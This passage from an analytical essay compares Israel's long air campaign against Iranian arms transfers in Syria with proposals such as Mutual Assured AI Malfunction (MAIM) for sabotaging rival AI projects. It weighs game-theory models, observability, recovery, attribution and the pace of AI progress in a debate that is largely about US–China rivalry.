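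Analysts disagree about whether the campaign helped Israel's army prepare for war. Schanzer credits it with teaching Israel to combine precise air power, detailed intelligence and speed, which he thinks gave Israel an advantage in the wars after October 2023. Shelah and Valensi, writing before those wars, thought the campaign diverted money and commanders' attention from preparing for a major war. They also warned that officers used to almost unlimited intelligence and tight central control would struggle without them. Their conclusions are a reason not to judge the army's readiness for a major war by the success of individual strikes.

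The later wars suggest that both were partly right. The practice helped Israel in the air but did much less for the ground forces, whose neglect had worried Shelah and Valensi.

Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, explain why it matters whether a state that is good at war is also good at limited attacks, or "hassling". In one of their examples, a state that is strong in both would get a payoff of 0.3 from hassling and 0.2 from war, so it hassles. A weaker state would get 0.05 from hassling and 0.1 from war, so it fights. The weaker state is more warlike because its limited attacks achieve so little. Kenkel and Schram apply this to Israel's 2007 raid in Syria. The ability to blind Syria's air defences would have helped Israel in a war, but it also made a single raid so effective that Israel did not need a war. The same reasoning could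 explain why Israel, with such a strong air force, spent ten years attacking convoys rather than going to war.

### Models in which hassling keeps the peace

In his better-known work, *Hassling* (2021), Schram favours limited attacks, arguing that they can replace a more destructive preventive war when the rising state has ruled out a peaceful bargain. His cases are Israel's 2007 raid, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014.

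The formula for *t* shows how both of Schram's results can be true. If the rival can't hassle at all, *F* is zero, and in the worked example it will tolerate an investment of only 0.20, so there is war if the rising state has already committed itself to 0.225. If the rival has even a weak ability to hassle, it will tolerate 0.225, and there is peace. But if the rising state can still choose its investment, it can use the extra tolerance to invest more. Hassling therefore looks better when the other side's programme is already fixed than when the other side can respond by enlarging it.

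*Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) gives another reason why hassling might prevent war. In Liu's model, hassling hurts both sides and can continue after one of them has won, as when guerrillas fight on after their government falls, which makes victory worth less. For example, if a declining state has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, war is worth 70 to it, before subtracting losses from fighting. If continued hassling would destroy 40% of the prize, war is worth only 42, and the state may prefer to negotiate. Liu finds that preventive war becomes less likely as the average damage from hassling increases, but accepts that some levels of hassling could make war more attractive.

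Liu's model poorly describes the strikes on Syria, which hurt one side far more than the other. It also predicts that the two states will agree to stop hassling once the shift in power is over, a point Israel and Iran never reached. The model better describes Israel's position in Lebanon, where an invasion might have left Israel fighting guerrillas for years.

*Putting Yourself Out There* (Schram and Yoder, 2025) models trust between a rising state and a rival that does not know whether the rising state is hostile. If the rival could only do nothing or go to war, it might attack a friendly state by mistake. If it also has limited responses, it can answer a small challenge with a small attack or no attack. A friendly state can then show its intentions by holding back, and war does not occur in the model.

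*Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a similar conclusion about limited containment. A hostile state gains less by pretending to cooperate if its rival will keep some precautions in place even when it cooperates. Cooperation is therefore more likely to be sincere, and the rival takes less risk by believing it.

Iran's conduct in Syria left Israel little doubt that Iran was hostile. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that preventive war is rational only when the two sides' goals are known to be incompatible, and Israel could reasonably think they were. These models are more relevant to Syria after Assad. The new government has shown the restraint that Schram and Yoder's model predicts from a friendly state, but Israel has continued its strikes. Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival is paying attention, and it is worthwhile only if the rival then attacks less.

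A rising state might also want to reassure its rivals without giving up its growing strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The United States would have to persuade its adversaries that it would not use the advantage against them, either by sending costly signals or by making it difficult or impossible to do so.

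### Attacks on states that are not arming

In Schram's 2020 model, the rival can see the investment. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when it can't. The paper finds that if everyone can see a state arming, the threat of preventive war is enough to stop it, and there is peace. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

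Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. As a simplified example, suppose that 10 countries out of 100 are secretly building a weapon. Intelligence flags all 10, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 90, which is nine countries. A government that attacks every flagged country will be wrong in nine cases out of 19, or 47%. Now suppose that attacks become effective enough to deter eight of the 10 from building the weapon. Intelligence flags the remaining two and about ten innocent countries, so the government will be wrong about 83% of the time.

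The American invasion of Iraq fits this theory at least as well as it fits Schram's. The United States could not tell whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and it invaded even though Iraq had none.

Schram and Yoder dispute the idea that such mistakes are common. They disagree with Debs and Monteiro partly because their models differ in what the attacker can see. In Schram and Yoder's model, the attacker can see the challenge but not the motive behind it, so a friendly state can show that it is friendly by doing less. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the attacker can't see whether its rival is arming, so the rival can't reassure it by doing less.

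Most of Israel's targets in Syria before 2023 do not look like mistakes of this kind, because Hezbollah was arming and Iran was sending the weapons. But outsiders could rarely check a particular strike, and they never confirmed Netanyahu's 2018 claim about missile sites in Beirut. A government may also be tempted to launch a limited strike on weaker evidence than it would need for a war, because a mistake would have smaller consequences for it and it may never have to admit the mistake if it doesn't acknowledge the strike.

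### Which assumptions fit Syria?

Schram's 2020 model comes closest to the campaign. Iran could choose how much to send and where. Israel could see the bases and many of the convoys, though it often missed workshops in Lebanon and small parts carried in luggage. Iran also had reason at first to be unsure how far Israel would go. After ten years of strikes, Iran presumably knew much more, and Schram's predictability result suggests that this may have hurt Israel.

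There is some evidence that Iran was emboldened, but not much. Its build-up in Syria grew after Israel had spent several years answering shipments with limited strikes. Iran also tolerated losses while its network expanded, as if they were routine. But it was in Syria largely to save Assad and keep its route to Hezbollah, and it would probably have sent men and weapons even if Israel's strikes had been much less effective. Showing that the campaign emboldened Iran would require evidence that its leaders sent more men and weapons because they expected air strikes rather than war.

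Shelah and Valensi think the campaign backfired in a different way. They argue that its expansion helped to create the "axis of resistance", the alliance of Iran, Hezbollah and Palestinian groups, and made its members more willing to take risks. By 2023 they saw the alliance developing a counter-campaign. The timing fits their argument, but the alliance had other reasons to grow closer, including two that they also mention, Assad's survival and the American withdrawal from the region.

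Several of the model's assumptions fit badly:

- **Investing costs nothing.** Destroying a free investment can't discourage anyone from making it, so the basic model leaves out one way in which the strikes might have deterred Iran. Schram finds that better hassling can still backfire when investment is expensive.
- **There are only two states.** Iran supplied the weapons, Hezbollah received them and many of the bombs fell on Syrian soil. Iran may have been more willing to continue because Syria bore part of the damage.
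- **The two sides reach a settlement afterwards.** Israel and Iran had unwritten rules at best, and Iran's next shipment was often on its way soon after the last strike.
- **The costs of war are fixed.** Hezbollah's rockets made a war more expensive for Israel, and the formula suggests that this mattered more than hassling. In the worked example, doubling a weak hassler's *F* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the investment it will tolerate by 0.025. Doubling its cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by 0.1, four times as much. This may be why Israel tolerated a far larger arsenal in Lebanon, where it seldom bombed, than in Syria, where it bombed freely.

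Schram's model also includes only wars that one side chooses to start, so it leaves out accidents like the loss of the Russian Il-20. If emboldening leads a rising state to send more and its rival to bomb more, such accidents become more likely, and the model's 20% risk of war excludes any wars they could cause.

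## Who has proposed standing sabotage of rival AI projects, and on what terms?

The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage rather than a continuous campaign like Israel's. Governments would be able to wreck a rival's most dangerous AI project, in the hope of deterring anyone from starting one. Critics reply that sabotage would delay a project without ending it. If they are right, a government serious about its threat would have to attack repeatedly, and MAIM would start to resemble Israel's campaign in Syria.

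### How MAIM would work

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, set out the idea of sabotaging rival AI projects. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A country that alone had such a system might be able to dominate all others, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

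A bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but ordinary AI work would not. The paper's main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with no people doing the research. The first country to manage this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Other triggers are vaguer. The paper's appendix lists "critical capabilities" that include highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology, but David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the paper does not define precisely what would provoke an attack.

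States would respond in steps, starting with spying on each other's projects and moving to covert sabotage, which the paper compares to Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on the data centres where companies train and run AI. As a last step, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether a milder attack is enough.

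Proponents call this deterrence because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to begin it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of sabotage alone could be enough to deter, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument for a wider audience.

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM reverses the nuclear logic. Deterrence held in the Cold War because neither superpower could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends on everyone being able to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two differ in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching device and write that MAIM "represents AI preemption".

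Readers have also disagreed about whether the paper predicts sabotage or recommends it. Its authors deny that they advocate attacks. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, finds both a prediction that rivals will threaten each other's projects anyway and a recommendation that governments make that standoff more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest holding talks about what would provoke an attack, allowing inspections, and not protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

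### A threat in reserve or a continuing campaign?

A threat of sabotage works best when it never has to be carried out. The state says what it won't accept, prepares to attack, and waits. In a continuing campaign, attacks are routine, and each one has to do some useful damage by itself. Israel, for example, flew about three missions every two weeks for five years.

MAIM is a proposal to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt projects they see as "imminent threats", and that the arrangement needs to last only some years, until governments can agree on something they can verify. Israel's campaign had no such end point. A supporter quoted by the Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to put the strategy "into action", but describes it as deterrence, nonproliferation and competition, not as regular attacks.

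An older proposal was also conditional. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. Abecassis recalls his view that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a strike would enforce an agreement among many countries, whereas under MAIM any rival could decide on its own to attack.

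Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to describing a campaign in some passages. They point out that military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on foreign data centres, since that is their job even in quiet times. If a rival raced ahead regardless, other states would apply "escalating interventions" to show their growing alarm. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* goes further. It defends MAIM and suggests that stealing a rival's trained model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Spies can steal models without waiting for a crisis, so on that definition a campaign could begin long before anyone attempted a recursion.

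The closest thing to a standing campaign appears in tabletop exercises about a race between the United States and China, which Abecassis describes in an essay that does not speak for MIRI as a whole. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. Abecassis calls this dynamic stable but doesn't recommend it. The sample is small, and players don't face the real consequences of a mistake.

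Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis, Mazarr, and Wildeford and Delaney do not mention Israel's campaign between the wars. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar case, "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They were writing three months after American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

By the usual definitions, both that bombing and MAIM are prevention, because a research project is not an attack, however dangerous its results may be. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. Their argument resembles Charles Dunlap's last-chance argument for Israel's strikes in Syria. Kevin Jon Heller's answer to Dunlap also applies here: the feared attack must be more than hypothetical. But Dunlap's argument is stronger for superintelligence than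 for a truckload of missiles if superintelligence would leave other countries unable to defend themselves later.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, write that the threat works whether or not the victim can tell who attacked. They also write that early attacks can serve as a message that a line has been crossed. These claims are in tension, because sabotage that stays completely hidden can delay a project but can't warn anyone. Israel rarely faced this problem, since Syria and Iran nearly always knew who had bombed them, even when Israel kept quiet. But if an AI system comes out of training worse than expected, its developers may just look for a bug.

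### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in AI development looks like a missile launch. A country can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that a model better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a government can hardly forbid one improvement and allow the other. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do. Abecassis also thinks that a recursion is about the latest point at which a government could draw a line, and that it might move too fast for a rival to respond.

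Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout. The objection about small steps has also become stronger since 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. A laboratory where AI did 95% of the work would not have crossed the proposed line of *fully* autonomous research, but its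 rivals might be just as frightened.

### Could a rival see it?

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that watching a rival's AI work reliably is harder than those who proposed MAIM admit. A state might hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if it did neither, outsiders could misjudge how dangerous its systems were. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Delaney is more optimistic about spying, since American laboratories probably can't keep China from following their technical progress, but thinks predicting what a new technology will do is far harder.

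Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They propose improving visibility by checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They argue that states would accept these checks because of the threat of sabotage.

Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, yet it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid the circularity by starting with espionage and moving on to inspections as the arrangement matures. That might work if nobody carries out the threat, but after the attack on the Karaj workshop, Iran kept the inspectors' cameras out of it for months. Actual sabotage may deprive the attacker of the information it needs to decide whether to strike again.

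### Would sabotage be enough?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gave in would lose its AI programme, just as it would if its rivals sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

A rough example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, trying for it costs 5, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, trying still brings in 10 on average for a cost of 5, so the state tries. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to deter it.

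MAIM's main example, though, forbids only a recursion. Suppose a state that complies can keep ordinary AI worth 20, and a state whose rivals sabotage it loses that AI along with the recursion. Sabotage then needs to work only a little more than 75% of the time to deter the state. A narrow demand is easier to enforce because the other side has something left to protect. But a more limited attack deters less. If the attackers spared the ordinary AI, the figure would go back to about 95%, since the state would risk so little by trying.

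Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Sabotage would probably only slow a project down, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and rebuild what they lost. To frighten a determined state, the attacker would have to threaten more than the project, which would make the standoff far more dangerous. Abecassis acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up at lower odds than a calculation like the one above suggests.

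Critics also doubt that the attackers could do enough damage. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though AI may change some of the reasons they did.

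Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's AI is easy to disrupt because its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They add that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions to everyone else by persisting.

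This reply includes the concession that the attacks may have to continue. Iran lost about seven weeks of production to the explosion at Natanz in April 2021. To stop such a programme from advancing, the attacker would need seven or eight successes like that a year, and the victim would learn from each one.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, with China as the attacker. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

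But the second step already includes the six-month delay, so by these figures the chance of such a delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17% of cases, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which could start a standing campaign that nobody had proposed, or a war.

### Would it stay limited?

Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Attacks on data centres might also alarm the victim more than the attacker intended, because the same computers support the economy and the armed forces. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might judge the risk of nuclear war worse than the risk of American dominance, in which case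 its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

Rendall and colleagues warn that after covert attacks, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. A continuing campaign would make this more likely than a threat held in reserve, because it would leave more hidden damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence invites conflict with or without MAIM, and that a ladder of limited attacks is safer than having no plan. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. This case for limited attacks is close to Peter Schram's argument that they can replace a preventive war.

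The reply is convincing only if governments would otherwise attack, and there is little sign of that so far. Mazarr sees neither Washington nor Beijing thinking in these terms, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over human-level AI unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's, whereas the debate over MAIM is mostly about the lagging country attacking the leader. If neither government is planning such attacks, a doctrine that encourages both to prepare them could create the danger it is meant to control.

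### Newer proposals and official statements

Most of the newer proposals would instead protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. Since neither would trust a promise alone, they would also disperse, conceal and protect their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say explicitly that they are not trying to restrict the pace of AI. These plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

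*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) asks the United States to deter theft and sabotage of its own AI by committing itself to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties. A detailed policy would stay largely classified, and a shorter public version would be deliberately less specific. The agenda calls the lack of such a posture a significant gap in American strategy. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that merely making rivals more confident of their safety might keep them from starting a war.

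Official statements are much less specific about attacking AI projects. In a cyber strategy published on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to use AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*. This promise covers cyber operations in general and is not a plan to sabotage Chinese laboratories, although the same tools might be useful for that.

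American politicians have talked more about winning the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Under MAIM, such a crash programme could give China a reason to attack.

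## Would the conditions that held in Syria hold between AI rivals?

Most of the conditions that held in Syria would not hold between AI rivals. Israel could bomb Syria for years because Assad was too weak to hit back and Russia tolerated the strikes. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither depends on a patron that could restrain it. Each would struggle to see what the other was building, and a damaged AI project could recover in ways a destroyed missile could not. The analogy works best for large data centres, which are few, conspicuous and hard to move.

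### Power

Israel bombed most freely where its enemies were least able to retaliate. In Lebanon, where Hezbollah could strike back, it mostly held back. The United States and China could retaliate against each other anywhere, so a government that followed Israel's practice would not bomb the other's data centres. This makes sabotage, at least by air strike, much harder than it was in Syria.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they note that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

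Some American analysts now discuss attacks openly. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for CNAS, a Washington think tank. The paper recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, Stokes's options include bombing Chinese data centres, which he calls the most dangerous choice and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might or might not do with them, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网.

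Nuclear weapons could also make a victim more willing to overlook small attacks. Washington and Beijing might ignore a minor cyberattack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union, both nuclear powers, kept quiet about their pilots fighting each other over Korea. Delaney notes that states already regard cyberattacks as normal, while bombing a rival's civilian AI projects is far outside accepted behaviour. A campaign between the two would therefore look more like the sabotage of Natanz than the bombing of Syria.

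Israel's hotline with Russia has no obvious counterpart either. Israel used it to warn a third party to stay clear of its strikes, but the United States and China would have nobody to warn except the target. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. That channel might help calm a crisis, but neither side could use it to announce an attack without alerting the target.

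### Visibility

Israel once knew that the weapons in a convoy of 25 trucks were in the eighth truck. A satellite can find a large data centre at least as easily as a convoy, but a picture of the roof doesn't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a dangerous model. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have.

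Evidence from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggests that counting a rival's chips would be a poor way for a government to judge its progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. If outsiders misjudge a company that sells its models to the public, a foreign government could easily misjudge a secret project. It might attack a laboratory with many chips but poor methods and overlook one with fewer chips but better methods.

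Stolen data would help but could also mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, but it doesn't capture what models learn in the second stage, when they are trained to solve science problems and write code. A spy who obtained the number would still not know how capable the finished model was.

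Even invited inspectors have had trouble judging how much AI speeds up a developer's research. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, studied this at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Spies could get around the redactions, but not the ambiguity of the evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

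Poor visibility makes sabotage harder to aim and mistakes more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it, and that governments could improve both abilities. Companies have begun to help with visibility. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

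But Anthropic publishes these figures by choice, to inform the public and governments. If a rival used such figures to choose targets, companies would have a good reason to stop publishing them.

### Recovery

When Israel destroyed a missile, Iran had to build and deliver another. An AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in several places and move its work to another site. Delaney thinks development might continue in hardened underground data centres, or in a network of sites that train one model together, though switching to either would take a lot of time and money.

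Kaplan's finding about algorithms matters here too, because an attack on a building leaves the researchers' methods intact. As Epoch AI, a research group, explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year. If an attack leaves a laboratory with a share *s* of its chips, the time it needs to get back to its old level without replacing any of them is:

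log(1/*s*) ÷ log 6 years

A laboratory that lost half its chips would need less than five months to make up the loss, and one that lost 90% would need about 15. Both figures are probably too low, because researchers need chips to test new methods, so losing them would also slow improvements in software. Kaplan, who attributes most of the recent progress to algorithms, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

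The victim could also recover by copying the attacker. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a world in which breakthroughs spread quickly through espionage and leaked weights. Anthropic says China has kept up partly through "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese laboratory set back by American sabotage could use American models this way to catch up. Iran seems to have copied an Israeli missile once, but it needed a captured missile to work from.

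Chips, unlike data, cannot be restored from a backup. They would be especially hard for China to replace while American export controls limit its purchases. An attack that destroyed thousands of advanced chips could do lasting damage.

Recovery makes sabotaging AI projects harder overall, because the attacks least likely to start a war are also the easiest to recover from. Israel rarely had this problem in Syria. It could warn the men in a truck and then bomb it, which destroyed the weapons while provoking its enemies relatively little. An AI developer can often repair the damage from milder attacks, such as corrupting a model during training, by returning to an earlier copy. Destroying chips does more lasting damage, but it usually means wrecking a building on the territory of a nuclear power.

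### Secrecy

Syria and Iran knew who had bombed them, but an AI laboratory might be unsure whether anyone had attacked it. It might then suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 serious failures a year and a rival causes one of them. Its investigators recognise a real attack half the time, but they mistake a tenth of the accidents for sabotage. In an average year they would correctly identify 0.5 attacks and wrongly report 1.9, so about four accusations in five would be false. If the rival stopped attacking and all 20 failures were accidents, the investigators would still report an average of two attacks a year, so the laboratory could not tell that the campaign had ended.

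AI may make the uncertainty worse. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution could become impossible, and that covert activity using AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

An attacker might even benefit from the victim's doubts. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then be afraid to use its own models for military work. Such a claim could do harm without any actual sabotage, whereas Israel destroyed things and kept quiet about it.

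To ignore an attack, both governments must also be able to keep it out of the news. Syria's government could deny that a convoy had existed. In the United States, Delaney points out, private companies make many of the key AI decisions. A company that found an intruder in its systems might tell its customers before the White House had decided how to respond.

### What a rival could do in return

Syria and Iran had few ways to damage Israel's weapons industry while Israel was damaging theirs. The United States and China could each answer almost any attack on its laboratories with the same kind of attack on the other's, which makes a campaign harder to sustain.

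American AI laboratories look vulnerable to sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that foreign powers have probably penetrated them already. It also warns that parts made in China could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Taiwan, which China claims, manufactures and packages most AI chips.

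China could also retaliate without a cyberattack. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's hold over critical raw materials and components, such as magnets and batteries, that makers of robots and other intelligent devices need. American companies' data centres abroad would be further targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

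Mutual sabotage poses a particular risk to the country in the lead. According to 华侨网, Stokes cites an estimate that the United States is months ahead of China. If each side delayed the other by six months, the American lead would stay the same, and the two countries would have antagonized each other without gaining anything, unless their purpose was to slow AI. If only China's attack succeeded, the lead might disappear.

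MAIM depends on both sides' projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, but a government would naturally try to protect its own projects before it began sabotaging its rivals'.

### What a six-month delay is worth

The pace of AI makes a short delay more valuable than it was in Syria. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest estimates of AI "time horizons" in November 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, it is doubling about every 3.6 months. A delay of *d* months therefore leaves a developer behind by a factor of:

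2^(*d*/3.6)

| Delay | Doublings missed | Difference in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, roughly the production Iran lost at Natanz in April 2021 | 0.4 | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |

The best public models have reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for six months, an undisturbed developer's models could manage tasks of about 86 hours, while a rival delayed for the whole period would still be at 27 hours.

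The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same is true of the 3.6-month figure, a six-month delay corresponds to a 2.9- to 3.6-fold difference in task length. The analysis could not test for one possible bias that might change the doubling time.

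A threefold difference in task length doesn't make one country three times as powerful as another. CNAS stresses that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might not always work. But leaders can fear a rival's advantage without being sure it will come. Burdette and Demelash find preventive war unlikely overall, but the newsletter Import AI highlights their finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring rapid change and a lasting advantage to whoever has it first.

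Fast progress would also tempt a government to attack early, for fear that sabotage would soon stop working, perhaps because the rival's AI would be able to defend its own systems. The government would want to attack before that happened, but it wouldn't know exactly when that would be. A steady doubling time does not create this temptation by itself, because a six-month delay sets the rival back by the same factor whenever it happens.

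ErnestScribbler also finds that the doubling time is robust but the horizons themselves are less so, since one plausible kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is more than four months of progress. A government that wanted to be sure of acting in time would have to attack at least four months before it thought necessary, and it would know far less about a secret foreign project than METR knows about public models.

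The pace may also be increasing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development, an early delay also postpones whatever the delayed models would have helped to discover.

Israel could usually wait for a safer night to strike, because a missile in a Syrian warehouse did not become more dangerous from one month to the next. Two AI rivals would have much less time, and each would be tempted to strike first and know that the other was too. The chance of a serious clash would build up over repeated attacks, as it did in Syria, but the rivals would carry out more of those attacks in a hurry.

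A delay that is valuable to the saboteur also does serious harm to the victim. Iran could replace a lost convoy, so it had little reason to go to war over one. A government that believed it had lost its chance of keeping up in AI might be much more willing to go to war.

### The case for the analogy

One argument for using Israel's campaign as a model is that AI targets would be easier to find than Israel's were. Delaney describes the computing power used for AI as "very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy". Israel had to find moving trucks, suitcases on passenger flights and workshops in small rooms, whereas a large data centre stays in one place and its owner cannot easily disguise it. Judging what goes on inside it would be harder.

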